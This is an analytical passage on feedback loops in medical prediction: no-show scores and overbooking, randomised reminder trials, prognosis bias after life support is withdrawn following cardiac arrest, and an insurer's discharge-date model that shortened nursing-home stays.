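One program in England uses predictions both to help patients attend and to overbook. NHS England's *NHS pilots artificial intelligence software to cut missed hospital appointments* (2023) announced a trial of software from Deep Medical at Mid and South Essex, a hospital trust where patients missed about 8% of appointments. The software offers evening and weekend slots to people who can't easily leave work. It also makes back-up bookings, which place a second patient in a slot that the first is likely to miss.

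A year later NHS England reported that no-shows had fallen by 30% in six months. The pilot had prevented 377 missed appointments, and the trust had seen 1,910 additional patients. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 377 is 30% of the total, patients would otherwise have missed about 1,260 appointments, so preventing or filling every one would have added only that many visits. Unless the figures refer to different sets of appointments, the other 650 or so visits must have come from elsewhere, such as slots that patients had cancelled at short notice.

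NHS England does not mention a control group. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Deep Medical* cites an independently assessed pilot in 2023 and projects from it that the trust will fill 110,000 slots now lost to no-shows. That is about 87 times the roughly 1,260 slots the pilot dealt with.

Deep Medical's own statements also differ. Its co-founder Benyamin Deldar said in NHS England's announcement that the software gets other patients into the 70% of missed appointments it does not prevent. He later told TriplePundit that back-up bookings recover about 45% of them on average. He also said the company only gets paid if it adds capacity. That gives it a reason to fill slots, but no direct reason to find out whether patients who had to share a slot came back.

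A better time and a back-up booking could affect attendance in opposite ways, and the trust's overall no-show rate combines the two effects. To separate them, the trust could check whether patients who arrived to find a second person in their slot missed their next visit more or less often than similar patients who had the slot to themselves.

Sheffield Children's, another English trust, used predictions only to offer help. It used a different developer's tool and sent an extra text message the day before the visit to families of children with at least a 50% predicted risk of missing it. The trust had expected 8,581 missed appointments over the year, based on a benchmark rate of 19.27%, and recorded just under 6,500.

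If the benchmark describes the children whose families got the texts, their scores were more than twice as high as they should have been before anyone sent a message. If it describes the trust's patients in general, it is the wrong comparison for a high-risk group. The expected total implies about 44,500 appointments, of which families missed about 15%. Much of the gap between that rate and the scores of 50% or more probably comes from scores that were too high, rather than from a self-defeating prediction, in which the texts prevented the absences the model predicted.

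When the predicted risk reached 85%, Sheffield's staff contacted the family and offered to pay for transport. Over 13 weeks they arranged travel or parking for 152 families and moved 129 appointments to more convenient times. Here a high score led to a better slot, which should weaken any feedback loop.

### When a missed visit ends the care

Some services discharge patients who miss one or more appointments and send them back to the referring doctor. The patient may then need a new referral and have to wait again. One use of the score in New York is to log repeated no-shows, and a service with such a rule could use that log to decide whom to discharge.

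Suppose a clinic discharges anyone who misses two visits in a row. Patients in ordinary slots miss 15% of their visits, and otherwise identical patients in worse slots miss 30%. By the tenth scheduled visit, the clinic will have discharged about 17% of the first group and 50% of the second. Doubling the no-show rate almost triples the share of patients who lose their care. The clinic's overall no-show rate may improve as these patients leave, as it may when long waits drive patients away.

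Discharge is especially harsh when the patient had no control over the absence, as with children who would lose treatment because their parents didn't bring them. English children's hospitals record these missed visits as "was not brought". In Sheffield, two of the main reasons were that parents forgot because they got no reminder and that they couldn't afford travel.

The patients affected may also be among the sickest. Flagel cites a Scottish study in which patients who missed more primary care appointments had a higher death rate, up to three times as high after adjustment for other illness. Among those with mental health conditions, it was more than eight times as high. David Hanbury, Deep Medical's other founder, told TriplePundit that missing two appointments in a row raises the chance of dying that year eightfold for someone with both a long-term condition and a mental health condition.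 The study does not establish his claim. Serious illness can both keep people from appointments and kill them, so we can't tell from the figures how many deaths the missed visits caused. The figures do suggest that a discharge rule would remove many people who badly need care.

### Unreliable patients or bad slots?

No study in Flagel's survey followed the same patients from score to appointment slot, attendance and then a retrained model, and neither did the deployments in New York, San Francisco, Texas or England. Flagel's search was not systematic, so such a study may exist. The New York log could not have shown the retraining step for the version in use, because Epic had developed that version on appointments from 2014 to 2017.

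Without such a study, other good explanations remain for why patients who have missed visits tend to miss more. In the Texas clinics, the odds of missing a visit were 66% higher for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, than for the privately insured. That difference would raise a 20% no-show rate to 29%, whereas an extra 15 minutes at the previous visit would only reduce it to 18%. Patients who lived at least 40 miles away also missed more visits than those within five miles. When Deep Medical phoned people its model had flagged, some said they couldn't afford time off work, and one could not see well enough to read the text messages. Blalock and colleagues mention an earlier endoscopy model that used other illnesses, depression-type disorders and substance use as predictors.

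Differences between patients can produce exactly the same pattern as a feedback loop. In one hypothetical clinic, half the patients have a 10% chance of missing any visit, the other half have a 40% chance, and everyone gets the same kind of slot. In a second, all patients are identical, missing 22% of visits in ordinary slots and 34% in worse ones, and the clinic gives a worse slot to anyone who missed their last visit.

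| Patient's recent record | No-show rate where patients differ | No-show rate where slots differ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in the long run | 25% | 25% |
| Missed the last visit | 34% | 34% |
| Came to the last visit | 22% | 22% |
| Missed one visit, then came to the next | 32% | 22% |

A model that uses only the last visit would perform equally well in both clinics. A longer history distinguishes the clinics, because a patient in the second clinic returns to an ordinary slot after keeping one appointment, while an unreliable patient in the first clinic stays unreliable. But if the second clinic counted every earlier no-show, its patients would stay in worse slots even after keeping an appointment, and this difference would shrink or disappear.

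If records showed which slot each patient got, researchers could compare the same person's attendance in different slots. This would account for differences between patients that never change, such as a lifelong disability, but not for temporary ones. Someone whose car breaks down may miss three visits in two months and then attend reliably again. If the clinic assigned that person worse slots during those months, the slots would appear to have caused the missed visits.

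To test for a feedback loop, researchers need no-shows or bad appointment slots that have nothing to do with the patient, and bad weather causes some no-shows of this kind. On days with severe weather in New York, the no-show rate was about 5.5 percentage points above its usual 18.8%, so more than a fifth of the no-shows on those days would probably not have happened otherwise. Those patients now have an extra no-show on file. If there is a loop, people who had appointments on stormy days should later get worse slots and miss more visits than similar people who had appointments the week before.

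The difference between the two groups would be small, because the storm changes the record of only about one patient in 18. If an extra no-show raised the later no-show rate by 12 percentage points, as in the second imaginary clinic, the groups would differ by about 0.7 points, and researchers would need roughly 55,000 patients in each to detect that reliably. They would also have to compare departments that overbook by score with departments that don't, because a missed visit might discourage a patient or let an illness get worse even if nobody looks at the score. If later no-shows rise only in the departments that overbook by score, the overbooked slots are the more likely cause.

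## What randomised trials of acting on no-show scores show

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to different treatment by staff, so differences between patients are much less likely to explain the results than they are in clinic records. Several trials have tested ways of acting on no-show scores. Most offered extra help to patients with high scores, and a few tested overbooking.

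### Phone calls to high-risk patients

Shah, Cronin and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Reminder Phone Calls to Patients at High Risk of No-Show*, describe a trial at a primary care clinic of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Patients there missed about 7% of appointments overall, but the trial included only the 2,247 whose predicted risk was at least 15%. All of them got an automated call three days before the visit. Half were assigned, by the last digit of their medical record number, to also get a call from a staff member a week before. The callers had learned to ask questions such as what the patient would be doing before the appointment, to prompt a concrete plan.

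The no-show rate was 22.8% in the call group and 29.2% in the control group, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.8). Staff made all the planned calls for only 73% of the call group, so more reliable calling might have reduced no-shows further.

Those rates count only the visits that patients either kept or missed. The picture across all bookings is less impressive:

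| Outcome, as a share of all bookings | Call group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Patient came | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| No-show | 16.0% | 21.4% |
| Cancelled | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Rescheduled | 14.2% | 12.2% |
| Other | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Extra visits account for less than half of the drop in no-shows, and the increase in visits could be due to chance. Many of the other patients seem to have cancelled or moved their appointments, which may free a slot for someone else but doesn't get the patient seen.

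Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a similar trial in 2022 at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that serves many patients with little access to care. Schedulers phoned randomly selected patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15% and offered transport or a remote visit to those who needed it. Flagel gives the no-show rates as 33% in the call group of 2,858 and 36% in the control group of 2,982. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% and 42%. Case Western Reserve University's press release, *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), reports a 36% reduction for Black patients, but a drop from 42% to 36% is a reduction of about 14%. The 36% figure seems to be the no-show rate among Black patients in the call group, mistaken for the size of the reduction.

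Automated calls can also reduce no-shows. Penn Medicine's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (2026) reports a four-week trial with 59,994 of the health system's high-risk patients. All got text reminders, and one group also got an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. The no-show rate was 9.6% with the call and 11.3% without it, and patients completed 77.8% of appointments, compared with 75.9%. The calls reduced no-shows most in the quarter of patients with the highest no-show scores.

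*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Zurich, found no benefit from phoning outpatients whom a model had flagged as likely to miss an MRI scan. A scheduling coordinator phoned 274 of these patients once, and another 460 got no call. The no-show rate was 21.9% in the call group and 22.0% in the control group. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size could still have failed to detect a reduction of up to about 6 percentage points. Assignment was also not fully random, because on days without calls every high-risk patient went into the control group.

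Patients who answered the hospital's calls missed 18.4% of their scans, compared with 26.7% for patients who didn't answer. People who answer the phone may simply be more likely to keep appointments, but without a control group, the hospital might have concluded from this difference that the calls worked.

### Texts, navigators and overbooking

*Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues, 2023) reviews seven randomised trials and one non-randomised controlled study. In the table, a risk ratio of 0.61 means 39% fewer no-shows than with usual scheduling.

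| What staff did for or with high-risk appointments | Studies | Risk ratio for no-shows | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder phone call | 3 | 0.61 (range 0.49 to 0.75) | moderate |
| Extra text message | 1 | 0.91 (range 0.89 to 0.93) | high |
| Call from a patient navigator | 1 | 0.55 | moderate |
| Overbooking | 3 | no common measure | very low |

The figure for phone calls is less certain than it looks. One of the three trials did not report enough data to calculate a risk ratio, so the range comes from the Boston trial and a small trial in Spain. The Boston trial found the weakest effect, with a risk ratio of 0.75. Oikonomidi and colleagues also judged that the way it assigned patients to groups carried a high risk of bias, presumably because anyone who could see a patient's record number could tell which group the patient would join.

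A patient navigator is a trained staff member who helps patients with whatever makes it hard for them to attend a visit. In the trial of navigators at a cancer clinic, their calls had a clear effect among white and African American patients, but not among Hispanic patients, Asian patients or people on Medicaid. The last three groups may have been too small to show an effect.

The overbooking studies come closest to testing the harmful link in a feedback loop, but they did not measure it. Cronin and Kimball (2014), in *Success of Automated Algorithmic Scheduling in an Outpatient Setting*, randomised 519 dermatology sessions either to double-booking guided by a no-show model or to the clinic's usual rules. An average of 15.7 patients came to each model-guided session, compared with 15.2 for the others. These averages exclude one doctor whose sessions the researchers had set up wrongly. With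 that doctor included, the difference could be due to chance. Doctors rated how busy they had felt after each session, but the researchers did not ask patients about their experience, and the trial did not report whether those who shared a slot came to their next appointment.

Reanalysing the trial's records would be an easy way to look for such an effect, because sessions were randomly assigned to follow the model or not. The two groups might not differ much, though, since schedulers double-booked patients in both.

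In an endoscopy trial, staff used predicted no-shows to offer other patients an appointment within two weeks, when the usual wait was more than 30 days. The clinic ran about half an hour longer on those days. Oikonomidi and colleagues report that no study in their review measured any part of patients' experience except time spent waiting in the clinic.

### What follows for a harmful loop

The trials of calls, texts and navigators show that what staff do with a no-show score can change attendance, which a feedback loop requires. In these trials attendance improved, so acting on a predicted no-show made it less likely to happen. The trials do not show that worse slots raise no-shows. A call may work by reminding patients of a visit or making it easier to cancel, so its success is little evidence of how people react to a six-week wait or a slot shared with another patient.

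The trials are relevant to one harmful policy, withdrawing help from people with high scores. Suppose a clinic used to phone all its patients but now double-books the high-risk ones and stops phoning them. If these high-risk patients resemble the patients in Boston, their no-show rate would rise from about 22.8% to 29.2%, even if the double-booking itself deterred nobody. The clinic would have a reason to stop calling them, because every successful reminder makes it more likely that both patients in a slot will turn up. No trial in the review tested this combination.

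### When successful calls make a model look wrong

Suppose the Boston model had predicted an average risk of 29.2%, the no-show rate in the control group. It would have predicted 414 no-shows among the 1,417 visits that patients in the call group kept or missed. Patients missed only 323, because the calls prevented the other 91. An auditor who looked only at the call group would conclude that the model overstated risk by 28%, even though its predictions were right about what would happen without the calls.

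If the hospital then lowered every score to match the audit, a patient at 18% would drop to 14%, below the 15% threshold, and would no longer get the call.

A model that underestimated risk could pass the same audit. If it had predicted 22.8%, it would look perfectly calibrated, and the calls would seem to have had no effect. An audit can also find an apparent error if it defines the no-show rate differently from the model. The control group's 393 no-shows are 29.2% of the visits that patients kept or missed, but 21.4% of all bookings. Mixing the two definitions would produce a gap of almost 8 points even if every prediction was right.

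Staff can make the opposite mistake and credit their own work whenever a patient predicted to miss an appointment attends. In *How Boone Health is using predictive no-show modeling to improve access*, a blog post from the health records software supplier MEDITECH, a hospital says that when a high-risk patient comes because staff intervened, it is a sign of success and not a failure of accuracy. That may well be true of a given patient, but staff can't discover that the model is wrong if they count every missed appointment as a correct prediction and every kept one as successful outreach.

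In Penn Medicine's trial, 9.6% of patients in the call group missed their appointments, compared with 11.3% of the control group, so the calls explain a drop of 1.7 percentage points. Patients qualified if Epic's model gave them a risk above 15%, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Comparing the Effectiveness of Different Appointment Reminder Methods*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Without a control group, a manager might compare the call group's rate with that threshold and credit the calls with a drop of more than 5 points. The rest of that gap existed without the calls, perhaps because the model overestimated risk, the text reminders sent to both groups worked, or the trial defined a no-show differently from the model. The registry entry describes a shorter trial with 32,925 patients, so the hospital may have changed other details as well.

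### How much the score contributes

A successful trial of targeted calls shows that calls work, but not how much targeting adds. Oikonomidi and colleagues found no direct comparison of reminders for high-risk patients with reminders for everyone, and Flagel repeated the point in 2026.

Targeting high-risk patients probably saves effort. In the Boston trial, calling 100 high-risk patients prevented about six no-shows. If calls reduced no-shows by the same proportion among all the clinic's patients, calling 100 patients at random would prevent between one and two. In *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018), a trial at 25 primary care clinics, two reminders worked better than one, particularly for high-risk patients.

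Comparing results across trials can mislead because their control groups differed. In earlier research, texting all patients cut no-shows by 25% compared with sending no reminder. In the review, targeted texts cut no-shows by 9% in a trial that compared two reminders with one.

A direct comparison could have three groups. Staff would call everyone in the first group, only patients with high scores in the second, and the same number of patients as in the second, chosen at random, in the third. Without this comparison, a clinic may credit its model with an improvement that came from the phone calls, and then trust the same score to decide whom to double-book.

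### Few services measure what their actions do

Flagel's table of research on no-shows and adherence has 17 entries, four of which are reviews. Of the 13 individual studies, five tested no intervention. Only two of them, the Boston and Cleveland trials, combined a no-show score, an action based on it and a randomised control group. The table omits the Penn Medicine and Zurich trials. It includes a primary care network in the United Arab Emirates that reported a 50.7% fall in no-shows after coordinators began contacting high-risk patients. That is more than twice the relative reduction in Boston, but the network only compared its no-show rates before and after the change.

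The three studies that learned from their own interventions did so without a model that predicts missed appointments:

- A trial with 60 diabetes patients in the United States adjusted daily text messages according to data from electronic pill bottles. Adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than without messages, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 points.
- A maternal health programme in India learned from past calls which women would benefit most from a call by a health worker. About 30% fewer women stopped listening to its voice messages.
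- Fourteen Israeli hospitals tested nine versions of a reminder text. The no-show rate was 14.2% with the best version and 21.1% with the standard one. The hospitals adopted the winner and stopped learning there.

A recent English pilot shows how staff may judge a model when they have no control group. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) followed nine outpatient services whose staff phoned patients according to their no-show scores. Three services had significantly fewer no-shows in the first phase, but all three were also trying other ways to reduce no-shows.

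The head of another service was sure that the calls worked, because the weekly no-show rate had risen when the caller was on leave and fallen when she returned. But that service's rate rose from 20.4% before the pilot to 22.2% over the whole first phase, then fell to 19.1% in the second. The trust kept the model and let each service choose whether to use it.

The score did not fully determine who got a call, either. Laverty and colleagues saw staff skip people on the list, apparently including some whose names were not obviously British. If those patients then missed more visits because they weren't called, a model trained on the records could wrongly rate them as less reliable.

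### What a trial over many rounds would look like

Even a good trial of worse slots could miss a loop if it ended too soon. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical patients, anyone who has ever missed a visit gets worse slots, where the no-show rate is 30% instead of 15%. Suppose a trial compares this rule with ordinary slots for everyone:

| Visit | No-show rate with the rule | No-show rate with ordinary slots |
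|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 17.3% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 26.5% | 15.0% |

A trial of one visit per patient would find no difference at all, and a trial of two would find just over two points.

The Boston trial lasted 24 weeks, and patients had fewer than two bookings each on average. The call group recorded 286 new no-shows per 1,000 patients and the control group 352. The model uses attendance history, so the calls should have lowered some patients' later scores. The trial was far too small to show whether the groups' attendance would still differ after the calls stopped. Even if each extra no-show raised a patient's later no-show rate by 12 percentage points, the groups would differ by only 0.8 points, and each had only about 1,100 patients.

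A trial designed to detect a feedback loop would keep each patient in the same group for years. *Text-messaging versus telephone reminders to reduce missed appointments*, a Geneva trial, randomised patients again at every appointment. That works well for measuring the immediate effect of a reminder, but most regular patients end up receiving both kinds, so their histories can't diverge as they would if each patient always received the same kind.

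Randomising whole clinics would also be better than randomising patients within one clinic. If a clinic used scores for half its patients and saved the early dates for the reliable ones, the other half would have to choose from what was left. Flagel suggests a stepped-wedge trial, in which clinics adopt a system at different times until all of them have it. This makes a trial easier to accept, but the comparison ends when the last clinic joins, possibly before a slow feedback loop shows.

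Each group would also need its own copy of the model, retrained only on that group's records. If the Boston hospital had retrained one model on both groups, the model would have learned an average no-show rate of 25.9%, which is too high for patients who get calls and too low for those who don't. In a trial that gave some patients worse slots, retraining on both groups would let the effects of those slots change the scores of patients who had never had one.

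Many clinics will double-book some slots whatever researchers want. The comparison clinics could assign the same number of double-booked slots by lottery, so that the trial would not add to them. As with the worthless score, the overall no-show rate might not differ between the two policies, so researchers should look at the patients who had high scores when the trial began. If acting on scores creates a loop, these patients should miss more visits in the clinics that use scores than in the lottery clinics, and their scores should rise further with each retraining.

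## Poor outcomes that follow from a poor forecast: intensive care and insurance

A clinic that wrongly predicts a missed appointment can discover the mistake when the patient arrives. If doctors wrongly predict that a coma patient will never wake up and switch off the ventilator, the patient dies, so they cannot discover that the prediction was wrong. Similarly, an insurer that stops paying for a nursing home on the day a model predicted the patient would leave may never learn how long the patient needed to stay.

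### How a poor prognosis becomes a death on record

After a cardiac arrest, doctors and relatives often withdraw life support when reflex tests, brain recordings or scans point to severe brain damage, as in Mertens and colleagues' hypothetical case of Hans. The records then link those test results to a death.

Researchers use such records to test new ways of forecasting. *The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* tested a score for brain damage on the MRI scans of 90 Swedish patients, 77 of whom had a poor outcome. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 63 of the 90, nearly always because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The median time from arrest to scan was 5 days, and the median time from arrest to withdrawal was 5.9 days. If all 63 patients are among the 77, only 14 poor outcomes happened without a withdrawal. The doctors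 may have used the same scans when deciding whether to withdraw life support, in which case a bad score partly predicts their decision.

Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment without a clear forecast. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, which compares practice with German guidelines, found that almost all deaths from brain injury followed withdrawal of treatment. Doctors had limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate. If a researcher counts those deaths as poor outcomes, every test result those patients had will look more ominous.

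### A haemorrhage score that predicted too many deaths

Doctors have known about this problem for decades. Becker, Baxter and Cohen concluded in 2001 that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of how patients fared after a bleed in the brain. They warned that withdrawing support from patients with a poor outlook biases prediction models. They also wrote that some patients in the worst categories can do reasonably well with aggressive treatment.

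In 2015, Morgenstern and colleagues published a study of patients who got full support. According to a teaching summary by the University of Maryland School of Medicine, 20.2% of the 109 patients, all of whom had reduced consciousness, died within 30 days. The summary describes this as "29.8% less" than predicted by the ICH Score, a points scale for grading brain haemorrhages. That seems to mean percentage points, in which case the score predicted that half of them would die.

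Full support may explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it. Of the 417 patients with reduced consciousness, 148 had a do-not-resuscitate order before the fifth day. The patients whose doctors and families chose full support may have had better prospects in ways the score did not measure. Care may also have improved since researchers published the score in 2001. These figures count survival, which can include severe disability.

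According to NEJM, existing haemorrhage models do not account for early decisions to limit care and may therefore be too pessimistic, particularly about severe bleeds. Doctors are also most likely to consider limiting care for patients with severe bleeds, so the forecasts may be least reliable where they are most likely to affect treatment.

### Experts review 1,431 deaths

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 people in a coma after cardiac arrest who were treated at one Pittsburgh centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died before anyone could tell whether they would wake.

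Thirty-eight specialists from several countries reviewed these deaths in groups of three or four. They saw the scans and brain recordings, and each separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Waking included being conscious but dependent on others.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts did |
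|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The paper's main result, 64%, includes every patient for whom at least one expert in the group was optimistic, so it is not the share of patients who would have lived. The median estimate was below 1%. Rounding each estimate down to the nearest threshold in the table gives a rough minimum of about 6 recoveries among the 1,431 patients using the most pessimistic expert on each case, and about 37 using the most optimistic. The exact estimates would give somewhat higher totals, but still far below 913, the number of patients in the 64%.

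The abstract also describes all 1,431 patients as having died after withdrawal, but 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook, and the other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included the 564 because doctors might have held back some treatments, such as dialysis.

Nobody can check the experts' estimates against what would have happened. The experts knew that the patients had died, and had learned to make forecasts in a field where withdrawing life support hides mistaken forecasts. Those who worked at the Pittsburgh hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders. The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts the outcome. No expert put any of these patients' chances at 25% or less. So the experts could recognise patients who were doing well, but the test did not include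 the doubtful cases where mistakes are most likely.

The timing of the withdrawals is more direct evidence that some came too early. A quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook happened within 37 hours of the arrest. Among patients who recovered, the median time to waking was 47 hours, and a quarter took more than 91 hours. So at 37 hours, most of the patients who would recover had not yet woken. Elmer and colleagues also cite two studies of early withdrawal across several hospitals, from 2016 and 2019. The 2019 study concluded that early withdrawal may cause additional deaths.

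### What a model would learn from these deaths

These studies all examined forecasts by people, sometimes with the help of a simple score. None followed a machine-learning model that doctors used to decide about life support. The loop can occur without such a model because doctors learn from experience. As Elmer and colleagues explain, each death after withdrawal of life support seems to confirm that the prognosis was poor, so doctors may become more pessimistic about the next patient. King and Mertens would call this a trust loop.

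A model trained on the same deaths would make similarly pessimistic predictions. Maria De-Arteaga, who also worked on the Pittsburgh study, and Elmer discussed this danger in a 2023 paper on machine learning in resuscitation. Developers have no correct label for a patient who died after life support was withdrawn.

Suppose 10 of 100 patients with the same test result would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw life support from 70 and keep treating the 30 who look most likely to recover. Seven of those 30 recover, but nobody knows that three of the other 70 would have recovered too.

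| What developers do with the 70 deaths | Recovery rate in the training data |
|---|---|
| Count them all as poor outcomes | 7% |
| Leave them out | 23% |
| Count them all as recoveries | 77% |
| Correct answer, if they knew it | 10% |

Elmer and colleagues report that most research has taken the first approach. If a hospital then withdrew support from everyone whose predicted chance of recovery was below 8%, none of the next 100 patients would recover and the next model would predict 0%, as in the ECMO hypothetical.

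*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Here, developers would get the right answer by counting each of the 70 deaths as about 0.57 of a patient, but they could calculate that weight only if they already knew that three of the 70 would have recovered. The paper also suggests learning from patients whose doctors continued treatment despite a poor forecast. But those doctors may have seen some reason for hope, in which case the estimated chance of recovery would again be too high.

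Elmer and colleagues propose using expert reviews to fill in the missing labels. This seems safest for the 518 Pittsburgh patients whose chances every expert put below 1%. For the others, averaging the estimates may produce a number that means little, because the experts may disagree for different reasons.

### Many poor forecasts are right

Patients whose treatment continues provide better evidence than expert opinion. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest, and their doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, 25 were alive with severe disability and 43 had died.

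Single tests were often misleading at first. In the first week, 24 patients lacked normal pupil and corneal reflexes, and five later had a good outcome. By the end of the second week, 17 patients still had this sign, and only one of them did well. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. This is reassuring, but only 33 patients in the whole study did well. Even if all 33 had enough tests to count, finding no errors would be consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as about 9%.

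Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients whose treatment was withdrawn early. Their test results were as bad as those of patients who did badly, or worse, which suggests that most of the withdrawals did not prevent a good recovery, though a few may have. The doctors also saw the test results and may have given less intensive care to patients with bad ones.

The same doubt affects studies from places where the law forbids withdrawal or the culture discourages it. Elmer and colleagues cite several, including one by a Korean hospital network. These studies avoid the most obvious source of bias, but doctors who cannot switch off a ventilator can still decide against dialysis or another operation.

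Continuing treatment can also do harm. A quarter of the German patients were alive with severe disability after a year, and some of them might not have wanted that. Elmer and colleagues accept that relatives can reasonably choose to withdraw treatment even when recovery is possible, so a self-fulfilling forecast does not prove that the decision was bad. But relatives who are told there is no chance of recovery, when the chance is really 10%, are deciding on false information.

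One partial remedy is to wait before withdrawing life support. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a trial in cardiac arrest patients, does not allow withdrawal for a presumed poor outcome until a formal assessment at 72 hours. The doctor who makes the assessment does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice about withdrawal. These rules should prevent some early mistakes, but we still cannot know what would have happened to patients who die after a later withdrawal.

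### A model that predicts the day of discharge

Older Americans often go to a nursing home for rehabilitation after a stroke or a broken hip. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, typically covers up to 100 days there after a hospital stay of at least three days. Private insurers run an alternative, Medicare Advantage, which must cover the same basic care, but they can stop paying when they judge that a patient no longer needs it.

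In a series for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) investigated how insurers make that judgement. Several insurers had hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, to manage this care. The naviHealth model, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients. It then predicts how long the patient will stay and gives a target discharge date.

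In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, the model predicted a stay of 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called that decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

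The company told STAT that medical directors decide coverage using Medicare's criteria, and that it does not use nH Predict to make those decisions. It described the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and nursing homes what care a patient may need.

### How a target could make the forecast accurate

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's case managers had to keep patients' total days in nursing homes within 3% of the model's forecasts in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. If the model predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target allowed them no more than 101. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. The company replied that the target was one of several measures, and that managers did not apply it to the care of individual patients.

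Such a target can make a poor forecast look excellent. In an invented example, the model predicts 10 days for each of ten patients. Left to recover at their own pace, they would stay 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 25 days. The insurer stops paying after day 10, and everyone who is still there goes home:

| | Patients leave when they are ready | Patients leave by day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total days for all ten | 130 | 93 |
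| Average gap between forecast and stay | 4.4 days | 0.7 days |
| Patients who leave too early | 0 | 5 |

The model underestimated what the patients needed, but anyone who compared its forecasts with the actual stays would find it accurate to within a day. The case manager would also have eight days left over and could use them to keep one of the sicker patients in the home until day 18. An overall target therefore allows some individual judgement, as the company says, but only if other patients leave early.

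According to STAT, the 2023 target included short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. If these stays counted like any other, a patient who got worse and went back to hospital on day 3 would have helped the case manager meet the target.

Retraining on shortened stays could make the forecasts even shorter. If the next model predicted the new average of 9.3 days for everyone, the insurer would cut stays to match, and later models would predict 8.8 and then 8.4 days. In this example, the forecast would keep falling towards the six days that the fastest patient needs. Appeals and extensions would slow the fall.

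STAT's reporting does not show whether naviHealth retrained nH Predict on stays it had helped to shorten. The company said it built the database over many years from providers' reports of the care patients received and how they fared, but declined to give details. How accurate a forecast looks depends on how the database measures a stay. Dolores Millam, who was insured by UnitedHealthcare, was forecast to need 15 days after surgery on a broken leg. The insurer stopped paying a few days after that period ended, but she stayed in the nursing home for nearly three months and got a bill for almost $40,000, which a judge later ruled the insurer should pay. The forecast would look nearly right if the database counted only the days the insurer paid for at first, but would be more than two months too short if it counted her whole stay.

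Even the length of stays from before nH Predict would not reflect medical need alone. Ziad Obermeyer, who studied the algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need, told STAT that length of stay also depends on family support, housing and what people can afford. Stays can be too long as well as too short. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, so a forecast that shortens stays may spare some people unnecessary weeks in an institution.

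### What investigators have found about denials

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from three insurers. Its figures cover requests to enter a facility, not decisions to end a stay. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for nursing home rehabilitation in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. For all types of care after a hospital stay, the refusal rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7%.

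The report does not show that nH Predict caused this rise. A company presentation from 2022 said staff complete nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the document was wrong if it implied that the model decided admissions. The company was also testing other automated tools at the time. One had increased refusals in a trial, which the company attributed to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed. The subcommittee called the data troubling regardless of whether the refusals came from software or from people.

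HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for nursing home rehabilitation, and patients or their providers appealed 18% of those refusals. The insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals overall, and 97% of those that naviHealth had issued.

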